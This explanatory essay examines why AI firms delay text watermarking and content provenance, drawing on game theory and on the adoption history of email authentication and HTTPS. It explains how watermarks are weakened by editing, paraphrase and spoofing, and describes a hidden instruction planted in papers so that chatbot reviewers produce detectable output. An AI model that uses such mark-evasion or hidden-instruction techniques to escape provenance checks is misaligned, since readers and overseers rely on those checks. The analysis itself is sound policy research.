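# Why AI firms delay safety features they all endorse: lessons from email authentication and web encryption

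## Provenance marking and the gap between endorsement and deployment

Provenance marking attaches a machine-readable mark to a text, image or recording to show that an AI system made or processed it. People usually cannot see or hear the mark. Large AI companies have publicly endorsed the practice since 2023, but for three years most of them released unmarked text.

In July 2023 major AI companies promised the White House "robust technical mechanisms" for telling users when content is AI-generated, and gave audio and visual media as the example, as Srinivasan recounts in *Detecting AI fingerprints* (2024). By August 2024 OpenAI had developed a text watermark but was still considering whether to use it, according to its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). On 2 August 2026 the European Union's AI Act began to require marks on generated content, and within days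 Anthropic disclosed that every new version of its model Claude would mark its text, as Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday describe in *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). Google, however, has marked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024, before the law applied. OpenAI followed in October 2026 with a plan to mark ChatGPT's text in the EU, which OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presents as a response to the Act.

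### Content Credentials

The common mark for images and other files is a Content Credential, a small signed note in the file's metadata (the descriptive data stored with the picture or sound). The format is an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group, and camera makers and photo-editing programs use it too. An image generator writes a note that names the tool and the actions it performed, then signs the note with the firm's cryptographic key. Anyone with software that supports the standard can check the signature and see which firm issued it. The credential can also record later edits. In an example from OpenAI, a user added a Santa hat to a generated caterpillar, and the credential recorded both the generator and the edit. Signatures are very hard to forge, so a valid credential produces essentially no false alarms.

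The note is stored beside the picture rather than in it, so a screenshot copies the pixels without the note. Uploads, downloads, resizing and changes of file format can also remove it, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), so it can disappear without anyone trying to hide it. In May 2026 OpenAI therefore added a second mark to its images, an invisible watermark in the pixels that uses Google's SynthID technology. The watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot but carries much less information than the note.

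Provenance marking is harder for text. When people copy a chatbot's answer into an email or an essay, only the words carry over, so a mark on text has to be in the choice of words.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example "The weather today was cold and…". The next word will almost never be "sugary", but "grey" and "overcast" would both fit, and a random number decides between them. The kind of watermark Google and Anthropic use leaves the probabilities unchanged and changes only the source of the random numbers. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their rolls from the digits of pi. Nobody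 at the table would notice, but someone who knew pi could work out from the list of moves that the rolls came from it.

Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, set out Google's version, SynthID-Text. It works as follows.

1. The software takes the last four tokens of the text so far, together with a secret key, and hashes them: it scrambles them into a number that looks random but comes out the same whenever the inputs are the same. This number is the seed.
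2. From the seed it derives a row of bits for every candidate token, each bit a 0 or a 1 with equal chance.
3. It draws a field of candidates using the model's ordinary probabilities (eight of them for a tournament of three rounds, repeats allowed) and pairs them off. In each pair the candidate whose first bit is higher goes through, and a coin toss breaks ties. The second round uses the second bits, the third round the third.
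4. The winner becomes the next token. The four-token window moves along by one and the process starts again with a new seed.

Dathathri and colleagues generally used thirty rounds. Running every match would take more than a billion draws per token, but the resulting probabilities can be calculated directly. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the rule. In each round, a token's probability *p* becomes *p*(1 + *g* − *r*), where *g* is the token's bit and *r* is the total probability of all tokens whose bit is 1. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" each have probability 0.5, and "grey" has bit 1 while "overcast" has bit 0. Then *r* is 0.5, "grey" rises to 0.75 and "overcast" falls to 0.25. The bits may well be reversed after a different four words, and averaged over all seeds "grey" still comes up half the time. Dathathri and colleagues call this property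 non-distortion, and it holds when each match has exactly two candidates. With more than two, the mark gets stronger and the quality of the text drops somewhat.

To check a passage, a detector needs the key and the text, but not the model or the user's prompt. For each token, it hashes the four preceding tokens with the key and computes the bits that marking would have assigned to the token. It then averages the bits over the passage. They average one half in unmarked text, where they behave like fair coin flips, and slightly more in marked text.

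### How evidence builds with length

A simplified mark with a single round shows why a detector needs a few hundred words. At a position where two words are equally likely, the two candidates drawn are the same word half the time, and that word's bit has a 50% chance of being 1. When the candidates differ, the chosen word's bit is 1 unless both bits are 0, so the chance is 75%. Overall, the chance is 62.5%. Where only one word fits, it stays at 50%. If 40% of the positions in a passage offer a choice between two equally likely words and the rest offer none, 55% of the bits will be 1 on average, compared with 50% in unmarked text.

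So the detector has to distinguish a 55% share of 1s from a 50% share. Among *N* tokens, the expected surplus of 1s over an even split is 0.05*N*, while the standard deviation from chance is 0.5√*N*. Their ratio is 0.1√*N*, so the evidence grows with the square root of the length.

| Tokens in passage | 1s expected, unmarked | Standard deviation | 1s expected, marked | Surplus in standard deviations | Chance that unmarked text scores this high |
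|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 5 | 55 | 1 | about 1 in 5 |
| 400 | 200 | 10 | 220 | 2 | about 1 in 40 |
| 900 | 450 | 15 | 495 | 3 | about 1 in 700 |
| 2,500 | 1,250 | 25 | 1,375 | 5 | about 1 in 3 million |

Real systems need less text because each token yields about thirty bits instead of one, although each round adds less than the one before. With "grey" and "overcast", the first round raises the share of 1s among its bits to 62.5%, while the second raises the share among its own bits to only about 61%, because the first has already used up some of the freedom to choose. OpenAI's text mark, textGrain, is built differently, but detection also depends on length. At a setting meant to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake, its detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token ones, Rijo reports in *OpenAI text watermark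 detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026). Rates were substantially lower for mathematics, which leaves fewer free choices of words. Code has the same limitation, and when Nemecek and colleagues ran the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two publicly downloadable models, detection on code stayed near chance.

Whoever runs the detector chooses how strict to be. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a university that checked 50,000 essays written by students without any AI would wrongly flag about 500 of them. Srinivasan doubts that 1% is good enough for education or spam filtering, and *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a rival watermark, treats a false positive in any legal setting as a possible wrongful accusation. Stricter thresholds require longer passages. In the simplified example, the average marked passage needs about 540 tokens to clear a 1% threshold and about 2,260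 to clear a one-in-a-million threshold.

Editing weakens the signal quickly because replacing a token spoils both its own bits and the seeds of the four tokens after it. A position counts as evidence only if it and the four before it are intact, so if an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, only about 24% of positions still count (0.75 to the fifth power). In OpenAI's tests of textGrain, according to Rijo, detection fell to 17% once a quarter of the words had changed.

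### What a mark proves, and to whom

A detected text mark is good evidence that a particular firm's model chose many of the words at some stage, but weaker evidence about authorship. If someone writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it, the translation carries the mark because Claude chose every English word, though the ideas and argument are the writer's own. Light proofreading usually leaves too few of the model's words to register, as Anthropic explains, but heavy editing and writing from scratch give the same detector result. Marks can also be forged. Dathathri and colleagues list "spoofing", planting a mark in text the model did not write, among the attacks that researchers are still working on.

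The absence of a mark proves very little about where content came from. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists innocent reasons a check might miss Claude's text: the passage is very short, someone has paraphrased it, it came from a model that predates marking, or a developer changed the sampling settings on certain older models. OpenAI's public image checker has the same limit. When it finds neither a credential nor a watermark, it does not determine whether the image came from OpenAI.

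A mark is also not designed to identify the user. Anthropic states that its watermark contains nothing about the person or the conversation. Nemecek and colleagues accept that the published method works this way but point out that outsiders cannot confirm that the deployed system does. A firm could give each customer a separate key and trace a text by checking which key fitted, and no one could tell this from the text.

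Each firm's text detector also finds only that firm's marks. Google and Anthropic both use versions of SynthID-Text, but with different keys, so hashing a passage by Claude with Google's key gives bits that are equally likely to be 0 or 1, as it would for human text. Publishing the keys would not solve this, because anyone could then edit a text until the mark disappeared or write one that carried it. Someone with an unattributed essay would therefore have to try one firm's detector after another and, as Srinivasan observes, still could not be sure of having tried the right one. Trying more detectors also produces more false positives. If ten detectors each flagged 1% of human text and their errors were independent, together they would flag nearly 10% of it.

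Few people have access to AI firms' text detectors. As of late 2026, Anthropic limits its detector to eligible organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and schools, plus some business customers with legal duties of their own, and OpenAI admits approved researchers and expert organisations case by case. Content Credentials are easier to check because one open standard covers every firm that signs. A similar system for text would require competitors to cooperate, for instance on a shared service that queries every firm's detector without revealing any keys. Dathathri and colleagues also see no easy way to enforce marking on models that anyone can download and run on their own machines.

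### Who pays and who gains

Marking adds very little computing time. In Dathathri and colleagues' tests, thirty rounds of the tournament raised the time per token on one model from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds. They also compared nearly 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini responses, and users' thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01%, well within chance. The developer's larger burdens are building and running a detector, answering for its mistakes, and losing customers who would rather not have their text marked. Marking may also harm some users. In 2024 OpenAI worried that a text watermark could stigmatise people who write in English as a second language and use AI as a writing aid.

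Most of the benefit of marking text goes to people who are not the developer's customers, such as a teacher who wants to know where an essay came from, an editor with a suspicious letter, or a platform trying to limit spam. The developer can use its own key to keep its model's output out of the training data for its next model, but this benefit is modest and doesn't require letting anyone else check for the mark. A firm that marks its text while its competitors do not thus takes on a burden mainly for other people's benefit, and its least satisfied customers can switch to a competitor. The *first-mover penalty* is the loss to a firm from adopting a safety feature while its rivals do not. A *holdout* is a firm that does not adopt a safety feature its rivals have adopted.

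Email authentication and web encryption also required work from one group while much of the benefit went to another. Three email standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, let a receiving mail server check whether a message comes from the domain it names. The domain's owner has to set them up, but much of the benefit goes to recipients, who would otherwise be open to forged mail. Web encryption, or HTTPS, encrypts traffic between a browser and a website and confirms the site's identity with a certificate. The site's operator installs it, but visitors get most of the protection from eavesdropping and impostors. The parallel with provenance marking is imperfect, because a bank wants its mail recognised as its own, while a student handing in a chatbot's essay doesn't want its source identified.

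Experts recommended email authentication and web encryption for years before most of the internet used them, and both spread after outside pressure arrived. Some of that pressure came from *gatekeepers*, intermediaries that can penalise those who have not adopted a feature. For example, a browser can display a warning on unencrypted sites, and a mailbox provider can reject unauthenticated mail. The rest came from *mandates*, legal or administrative rules that require adoption. A recent example of a mandate is the EU AI Act's duty to mark AI-generated content.

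Pressure of either kind can also produce *shallow adoption*, where a feature is deployed in a form that does not protect anyone. For example, a domain owner can publish a DMARC policy requesting that receiving servers take no action on messages that fail the check. Similarly, a Content Credential does not protect a platform's viewers if the platform strips it on upload, and a text watermark does not protect readers who have no way to get the text checked.

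## Models of when a firm adopts a costly safety feature

A firm can sincerely want its whole industry to mark AI-generated content and still have good reason not to mark its own. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, described the same pattern among hockey players, who kept playing without helmets after a stick to the head badly injured Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. One player told *Newsweek* that going without a helmet was foolish, that he did it "because the other guys don't", and that nobody would mind if the league made them all wear one. Another, Don Awrey, swore after seeing Green that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling adds that television viewers in Boston knew he still played without one. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote by secret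 ballot.

*Newsweek* attributed the players' reluctance to vanity, fear of ridicule and a belief that helmets make a player less effective. The real reason determines whether the league has to keep enforcing a helmet rule. A player who fears only ridicule will keep his helmet on once everyone wears one. But if a helmet slows him down, he gains an edge by taking it off while the others keep theirs on, so the league has to keep enforcing the rule. Schelling makes the same distinction in general terms: some good outcomes last on their own once people reach them, or even confidently expect them, while others need coercion, an enforceable contract, or some way of making each person's choice depend on everyone else's. Two invented examples, each with four firms, illustrate the difference numerically.

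### Example A: a dilemma

Four AI firms each earn 100 a year. Marking its content costs a firm 2. If any firm leaves its content unmarked, each firm that marks also loses customers worth 10, and the firms that don't mark share those customers equally. Every firm that marks adds 3 to the earnings of each of the four firms, perhaps because the public trusts AI products a little more.

| Rivals that mark | Firm earns if it marks | Firm earns if it does not | Gain from not marking |
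|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 100 | 9 |
| 1 | 94 | 106.3 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 97 | 116 | 19 |
| 3 | 110 | 139 | 29 |

A lone marker earns 100 − 2 − 10 + 3 = 91. If all four mark, nobody loses customers and each earns 100 − 2 + 12 = 110. A lone holdout pays nothing, gains 9 from its rivals' marks and takes customers worth 30 from them, so it earns 139. In every row the firm earns more by not marking. The firms are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody marks and all four earn 100 when they could have earned 110.

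Schelling describes such dilemmas partly by the size of the smallest group that can gain by cooperating even if no one else does. In Example A that group is all four firms. If three firms mark and one doesn't, the three earn 97 each, which is less than they earned when nobody marked. A voluntary agreement among only some of the firms therefore wouldn't benefit its members, and a law that binds only three firms would leave those three worse off than no law.

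A firm also gains more from not marking as more of the others mark, so the last firm is the hardest to persuade. Suppose a regulator fines every firm that does not mark. A fine of 10 gets one firm to mark, a fine of 15 gets two, and a fine of 20 gets three. The fine must be more than 9 for any firm to start marking, and more than 29 for all four to mark and keep marking. If the regulator later drops the fine, the first firm to stop marking gains 29 and the rest follow. A subsidy for marking would change the firms' choices just as well, but the regulator would have to pay the four firms more than 116 a year in total to raise their combined earnings by 40, whereas a credible fine costs the regulator little because every firm complies.

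Firms are deterred by the risk of losing customers, not by the direct cost of 2. Each firm gets 3 back from its own mark, so it would mark alone if its customers stayed. If the customers at stake are worth *x* instead of 10, a firm gains *x* − 1 by not marking when no rival marks and 3*x* − 1 when all three do. If *x* were below one third, all four firms would mark without any prompting. The case for a dilemma therefore depends heavily on how many customers would leave, which researchers have tried to measure with surveys and experiments.

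Schelling also notes in passing that enforcement usually depends on whether anyone can observe individual choices. Outsiders cannot see a text watermark without the firm's detector, so four firms that agreed to mark their text would need some way to check on each other. He adds that a rule can change how people feel about what it requires. Wearing a helmet by choice may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing one the league requires. Similarly, customers might resent a firm that chose to mark their text but accept it from a firm that was required to.

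### Example B: a coordination problem

Now suppose the four firms are deciding whether to support a common format for marks. Supporting it costs a firm 10 a year and returns 4 for each *other* firm that supports it. A firm that stays out neither gains nor loses.

Suppose four firms are each deciding whether to adopt a costly safety feature. A firm that adopts alone loses 10. It loses 6 if one other firm adopts and 2 if two others do, but it gains 2 if all four adopt. No firm wants to go first, but once all four have adopted, none wants to stop. Both outcomes are stable, and every firm prefers the one in which all four adopt.

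Here temporary regulation is enough. A fine of more than 10 for staying out brings in all four firms, and the regulator can then repeal it, because a firm that left would lose its gain of 2. A rule that binds only three firms also works, since the fourth will choose to spend 10 to get back 12. Binding only two firms fails, because a third would still lose 2 by joining, and the first two will leave when the rule lapses. In Example A, by contrast, when the rule bound three firms, the fourth stayed out and earned 139.

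*Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) shows that the benefits of a shared standard can trap an industry in an inferior one, even when every firm would gain by switching. This "excess inertia" can occur when firms have incomplete information, but not when they have complete information and identical preferences.

Suppose the firms in Example B decide in a fixed order, each sees the earlier decisions, and none can reverse its own. If everyone knows the numbers, the fourth firm will adopt if the first three have. The third firm knows this, so it will adopt if the first two have, and by the same reasoning the second will adopt if the first has. The first firm can therefore adopt safely.

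Now add a little doubt. Suppose each firm thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that any given rival will refuse to adopt whatever happens. One refusal is enough to stop the process, because later firms then know that at most two others can join them. The first firm faces these prospects:

| What the three rivals do | Chance | First firm's result |
|---|---|---|
| All three follow | 72.9% | +2 |
| Only the last refuses | 8.1% | −2 |
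| The second firm follows, the third refuses, the fourth stays out | 9% | −6 |
| The second firm refuses and nobody follows | 10% | −10 |

The first firm would lose about 0.24 on average by adopting, so neither it nor any other firm adopts, even though there is a 73% chance that all its rivals are willing.

Farrell and Saloner also considered how far communication between firms can solve the problem. It should help a great deal in Example B, because a firm gains from its rivals' adoption only if it adopts too, and so has no reason to claim a willingness it lacks. In Example A it should help very little. Every firm there gains when a rival marks, so even a firm that never intends to mark has good reason to recommend marking to the others. The promises that AI companies made in 2023 would look much the same in either situation.

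*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) deals with a gradual move away from a technology that people already use. Early adopters bear more than their share of the temporary incompatibility, which can again produce excess inertia. But those who stay with the old technology are stranded if the new one replaces it, so the move can also go too fast, which Farrell and Saloner call "excess momentum". An email sender is stranded in this sense if its mail is still unauthenticated after large mailbox providers begin to require authentication.

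### How internet security protocols get their first adopters

Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to add security to an internet that already worked without it. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) models users who each face a fixed cost of adopting and a benefit that never falls, and usually rises, as others adopt. The benefit starts below the cost for everyone, but past a tipping point it exceeds the cost and adoption continues on its own. The model assumes that users can switch instantly and lose nothing by waiting, so each user sensibly waits for the others.

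Protocols that prove who sent a message have an extra difficulty, because the recipient needs to know whether the sender has adopted them. Suppose Bob's software can check signatures and he receives an unsigned email that claims to come from Alice. The message is a forgery if Alice signs all her mail, but it may well be real if she has never adopted signing. Bob doesn't know which is true. If he accepts unsigned mail, the signatures protect him from very little, and if he rejects it, he loses mail from everyone who hasn't adopted yet. Ozment and Schechter proposed a secure public record of who has adopted, which they hoped to build on DNSSEC, a system of signatures for the internet's address book.

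Bob's problem is harder with text watermarks. A list of the firms that mark their text would not help a teacher much, because an essay, unlike an email, does not show which firm it came from. A missing mark is useful evidence that a person wrote the essay only when nearly all AI text carries a mark that survives editing.

Ozment and Schechter list six ways to get a protocol started. A government can require everyone to adopt, or require only enough users to reach the tipping point. Designers can bundle the protocol with something people already want. A large organisation can adopt for its own internal use, groups can agree to adopt together, and a subsidy can lower the cost. Their case studies suggest that the details of each method matter a lot:

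- SSH, a protocol for controlling a remote computer securely, spread easily. Its commands closely resembled those of the insecure tools it replaced, and administrators already worried about stolen passwords. An organisation got nearly the full benefit as soon as it switched its own machines, whatever the rest of the world did.
- IPsec, which can encrypt and authenticate any internet traffic, also found users inside organisations, mostly for private networks that connect staff to a company server. Those uses gave outsiders no benefit, so they did little to spread the protocol any further.
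- HTTPS had a partial mandate. Visa and Mastercard required it of online merchants, but this did not carry other sites past the tipping point. In 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 certificates, when .com alone had 40 million registered names. Certificates cost between $20 and almost $1,000. Browsers still tried the unencrypted version of a site first, and most users could not tell whether protection was on.

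HTTPS is the most useful case for AI marking because it shows that installing a feature doesn't guarantee protection. A merchant could do everything the card companies asked and its customers could still miss an attack, because checking was left to people who were bad at it. Web encryption spread much further after browsers took over the checking and began warning users.

Unlike in Example A, though, nobody in Ozment and Schechter's model loses customers to a rival by adopting early. The early adopter pays for the feature and gets little in return, as in Example B. That seems a fair description of a company that signs its email, but it may not fit a chatbot whose users can open a competitor's website in seconds.

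### Competition between AI firms

Recent economic models of AI competition mostly concern how early firms release products or how fast they develop them, and only indirectly the features they add. They are still useful here because they show what determines whether an industry resembles Example A or Example B.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms over two periods. Each firm has a new AI system that may be unsafe. A firm that releases in the first period learns for certain whether its system is safe. If the system does harm, the firm withdraws it and pays for part of the damage. A firm that waits can run a private test, which catches some share of unsafe systems and never flags a safe one. The firms' risks may be linked, since AI systems tend to share methods. The first firm to release a safe system keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives.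 The model covers cases where immediate release loses money on average, so a firm can gain by waiting.

Invented numbers make the formulas easier to follow. Suppose a firm that has the market to itself earns 100 per period from a safe product and loses 100 from an unsafe one, and the chance of being unsafe is 55%. Both systems are safe or both are unsafe, and the test is perfect. If both firms wait, each expects 22.5, which is a 45% chance of earning 50 from half the market. If both release early, each expects 17.5, because they also split an expected first-period loss of 10. If only one releases early, the payoffs depend on how much of the market it keeps.

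| Share kept by a firm that releases first | Release alone | Wait while rival releases | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 18 | Both wait |
| 70% | 21.5 | 13.5 | Both wait, or both release early |
| 80% | 26 | 9 | Both release early |

With an 80% share, the firms are in a dilemma like Example A. Each releases early whatever the other does, and both end up with 17.5 instead of 22.5. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. With a 70% share, the firms have a coordination problem. Neither would release early first, but each would follow at once if the other did. Choi and colleagues name this case after the fear of missing out, and show that it greatly widens the range of conditions under which both firms may rush. A race is also more likely when the firms' risks are more closely linked, because both products are then more likely to turn out safe, and a head start is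 worth most when the rival will also have something to sell.

The same model can produce the opposite failure. This happens, for example, when the chance of being unsafe is 60%, the test catches only 75% of unsafe systems, and the first firm keeps 60% of the market. If both firms wait, each expects about 6.9. If only one releases, it expects 4, while its rival learns from the release and expects 16. Together they would expect 20 if one went first and 13.8 if both waited, but neither has an incentive to go first.

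This second result applies naturally to text marking, although Choi and colleagues leave firms' investment in safety out of the model. Nobody knows in advance how customers will react to marked text. The first firm to mark its text risks losing customers, while its rivals can learn from the result without taking that risk, so every firm has a reason to wait for another to go first. If this is why firms wait, the delay should end soon after one of them reports a good result. In 2024 Google reported that users rated marked and unmarked Gemini responses alike, yet Anthropic and OpenAI announced text marking only after the European rules took effect. This is some evidence against the explanation, but it isn't decisive, because the ratings measured whether marked responses read as well as unmarked ones, not how many users would leave once they knew about the mark.

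In Choi and colleagues' model, a single firm's interests match the public's when its liability equals the social harm divided by one plus the consumer benefit, with the firm's own profit set to 1. Two firms would still race under that rule. To prevent this, governments would also have to reduce the advantage of being first, for instance by supporting open models, or make the firms' technologies less alike. Where governments can do neither, Choi and colleagues see a case for direct regulation such as the EU AI Act.

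Other models find a similar split between industries that are bound to race and industries that might stop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continuously choose their development speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. When the risk of disaster is intermediate, racing and going at a safe pace can both be stable. Low risk favours racing. Faster safety progress favours the safe pace but does not rule out racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Invisible watermarks would similarly weaken an agreement to mark AI output.

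Competition need not weaken safety if buyers bear the losses from unsafe products. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a provider sells access to a model to other businesses, which pay when something goes wrong. They will pay more for a safer model, so the provider invests in safety to charge higher fees, and competition among those businesses generally increases the investment. The result assumes that the businesses are alike, but the most important condition for marking is that the buyer wants a safer model. A company with its own legal duty to label AI content would want marking, but a student who hopes to pass off an essay as unaided work would not.

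Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask what would help AI companies cooperate when competition pushes them to cut corners. They identify five factors, which correspond closely to the numbers in Example A. Cooperation is more likely when a firm:

1. trusts the others to cooperate (the chance that rivals will mark);
2. gains more when everyone cooperates (110);
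3. loses less by cooperating alone (91);
4. gains less by letting the others cooperate without it (139);
5. does worse when nobody cooperates (100).

Trust helps much less than the other four in a dilemma like Example A. A firm that is certain its three rivals will mark still earns 139 by skipping and 110 by joining them. More trust increases the temptation to skip, because that temptation grows with the number of markers. In Example B, only trust is missing. A firm joins as soon as it expects more than 2.5 of its three rivals to do so, which means thinking each of them more than about 83% likely to adopt. In Example A, the industry would need the lone holdout's earnings to fall below 110 before investing in trust-building.

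Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply this kind of reasoning to text watermarks. They name four obstacles: users can switch to unmarked services, someone has to control the detector, editing can remove the marks, and a yes-or-no label ignores the human effort in AI-assisted text. They see misaligned incentives as the root problem and doubt that regulation alone can fix it, since laws don't apply across borders and anyone can run an open model.

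They propose using watermarks where the person who controls the mark also benefits from it. A developer can use them to filter its own training data, and a company can mark summaries of confidential documents to trace leaks. A conference organiser can hide an instruction in the papers it sends to reviewers, so that a chatbot given one of those papers writes a review with a detectable pattern. This doesn't require the chatbot's developer to add a watermark, but it fails if the chatbot ignores the instruction or the reviewer notices and deletes it.

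These uses seem realistic, but they avoid the original problem more than they solve it. From the public's point of view, marking text only to clean training data is shallow adoption. Liu and colleagues also reason about why users would switch but do not measure how many would. Google's experience does not fit the strongest version of their argument. It marked Gemini's text for about two years while its main rivals did not, whereas in Example A a lone marker should give up. Google could evidently tolerate the penalty, perhaps because few users noticed or cared, or perhaps because Gemini's place among its other products kept them from leaving.

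### Three explanations of delay

These models suggest three different reasons why firms might endorse marking for years without doing it.

The first model is the first-mover penalty, as in Example A. If it is right, we would expect firms to privately want a rule that binds every competitor and to worry a great deal about exemptions. We would also expect firms whose customers can't easily leave to mark earliest, and adoption to fall back if enforcement ends.

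In the second model, marks lack a complement. A complement is something that makes another product useful, as a lock makes a key useful. Even if no firm fears losing customers, a mark has little value while teachers, editors and platforms have no easy way to read it, and nobody builds tools to read the few marks that exist. If this model is right, Content Credentials should spread before text marks because they are easier to check. A good checking tool that people already use should also raise adoption without any law, while a law that requires marks but provides no way to check them should produce many marks and very little protection.

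The third explanation is that firms endorsed a feature that is not worth its cost. In Example A, if each mark added 0.3 to every firm's earnings instead of 3, each firm would earn 99.2 if all four marked, which is less than it would earn if none did. The firms would vote against the rule in a secret ballot, but each might still praise marking in public, since praise is free and pleases governments. Whether marking should be required does not depend on the firms' earnings alone. It could still be worth requiring for the sake of readers and teachers, whose benefits are not counted in those earnings, or it could be a poor idea if marks are too easy to remove and false accusations too damaging.

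| What happens | First-mover penalty | Missing complement | Not worth its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm marks alone | It loses customers | Very little changes | It pays the cost for little return |
| Firms vote in secret on a rule for everyone | They favour it | They favour it if checking comes too | They oppose it |
| Checking becomes easy and common | The penalty may grow, as marks now expose users | Adoption rises unprompted | Adoption barely moves |
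| An enforced rule ends | Adoption falls back | Adoption lasts if people still check | Adoption falls back |

Easier checking is probably the most informative of these tests, because the first two explanations predict opposite effects from it. A student has no reason to avoid a marked chatbot while the teacher cannot read the mark, but would have a reason to switch to an unmarked rival if every school had a reliable detector. The missing complement, here the detector, may therefore be hiding a first-mover penalty. Even if no customers have left so far, some might leave once the mark is easy to check.

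Public endorsements do not help to choose between the three explanations, since all of them allow for endorsements. A jump in adoption after a gatekeeper acts may not help either. When a large mailbox provider starts to reject unauthenticated mail, it both supplies the missing check and punishes holdouts, so a jump in adoption fits the first two explanations. It also fits the third if senders complied only because they had to. It helps to know how many senders had adopted authentication before the rule, and whether they later did more than the rule required.

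## Measurements of email authentication, 2004 to 2026

Domain owners publish their email authentication settings in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book, where anyone can read them. Researchers have scanned these settings in bulk since at least 2015, before and after a US government order and a set of rules from the largest mailbox providers. The scans make it possible to measure how many senders had adopted authentication before a rule took effect and whether they later did more than it required.

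### How a receiving server checks a message

Email's basic protocol dates from 1982 and has no way of checking who sent a message. Each message carries a return address, which the sending server gives when it hands the message over, and a "From" address, which the reader sees. The two need not match. Hu, Peng and Wang (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Adoption of Anti-Spoofing Protocols in Email Systems*, sent a message to their own Yahoo account with visa@uscis.gov, an address at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, in the From line, and it reached the inbox without any warning. Their illustration of such a message has a return address at the attacker's own domain.

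A server that runs all three checks on this message proceeds as follows.

1. **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework). A domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server looks up the list for the domain in the return address, here attacker.com, and checks whether the server now connecting is on it. The attacker wrote that list, so the message passes.
2. **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail). The sender's server signs each message with a private key, and the domain's owner publishes the matching public key, which the receiving server uses to check the signature. The attacker cannot sign as uscis.gov but can sign as attacker.com, or leave the message unsigned, as many honest senders do.
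3. **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance). The receiving server looks up the DMARC record of the domain in the From line, uscis.gov. The message passes only if it passed SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches that one. It passed for attacker.com, so it fails.

The policy in the uscis.gov record determines what happens next. Under *none*, the server treats the message as it would have without DMARC. *Quarantine* is a request to treat the message as suspicious, which usually means sending it to the spam folder, and *reject* is a request to refuse it. If uscis.gov has no DMARC record, the server has only an SPF pass and no instructions for handling the failure.

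The owner can also list an address for reports. Receiving servers then send that address regular summaries of the mail that used the owner's domain name and whether it passed. A careful owner starts at "none" with reports switched on, uses them to find legitimate mail that fails, fixes the cause and then moves to "reject".

Receiving servers can ignore even a "reject" policy. *Re-examining Email Spoofing in the Context of Spear Phishing* reports that 13% of forged messages in its tests still reached the inbox when both sides had strict settings. DMARC also does not stop a criminal who registers a lookalike domain and authenticates it properly.

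### Why senders held back

Engineers drafted DKIM in 2004 and proposed SPF around the same time. DMARC followed in 2015. To find out why so few domains used them, Hu and colleagues wrote to the administrators of 4,000 of the most popular domains. Nine agreed to take part, seven in writing and two in person. Their answers suggest possible reasons, but there are too few to show how common each reason is.

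Hu and colleagues could also test the mail services of eight of the nine. Seven ran all three checks on incoming mail, but only three published both an SPF list and a DMARC record. A university administrator explained the difference by saying "I am not motivated to set up SPF". This person wanted the people who write to the university's users to set it up. An organization that publishes these records gains a better reputation, which matters a lot to a bank that criminals like to impersonate and much less to most others. Another administrator was waiting because too few domains had adopted the standards to make the work worthwhile.

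Waiting makes sense for a domain that handles mail, because its benefit from adopting grows as others adopt. Hu and colleagues fit these domains to Ozment and Schechter's tipping-point model. Many domains handle no mail, but criminals can still put them in a From line. The owners of these domains have no tipping point, because their costs and benefits stay the same however many others adopt. If the benefit is too small for them today, it will still be too small when everyone else has adopted.

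The administrators also worried about losing real mail, which honest senders can do in several ways:

- A student forwards university mail to a Gmail account. It now arrives from the university's server, which is not on the original sender's SPF list, so SPF fails.
- A mailing list adds a footer to each message. The text no longer matches the signature, so DKIM fails, and SPF fails too because the list's server sent the message.
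- A department buys an email marketing tool without telling the central IT staff, who therefore never add it to the list.

Suppose a university sends 100,000 messages a day and 2% come from tools nobody has listed. If it moves to "reject", it could lose up to 2,000 legitimate messages a day, and its own staff will complain. The people it protects from forged mail mostly work elsewhere and won't know about the protection. Staying at "none" causes the university almost no trouble.

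Unlike a firm in Example A, a sender loses no customers by going first, but much of the benefit goes to outsiders no matter how many others have adopted authentication. Wide adoption alone may therefore not persuade domain owners to move on to "reject".

### What scans found before the providers' rules

In 2015 about 40% of the million most popular websites had an SPF list and 1% had a DMARC record. *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM*, a study from that year that used Gmail traffic, found that Gmail, Yahoo and Outlook all authenticated their mail, while over 700,000 smaller servers lagged behind. When Hu and colleagues repeated the scan in January 2018, SPF had risen to 44.9% and DMARC to 5.1%. These scans leave out DKIM because its public key is stored under a label that appears only in message headers.

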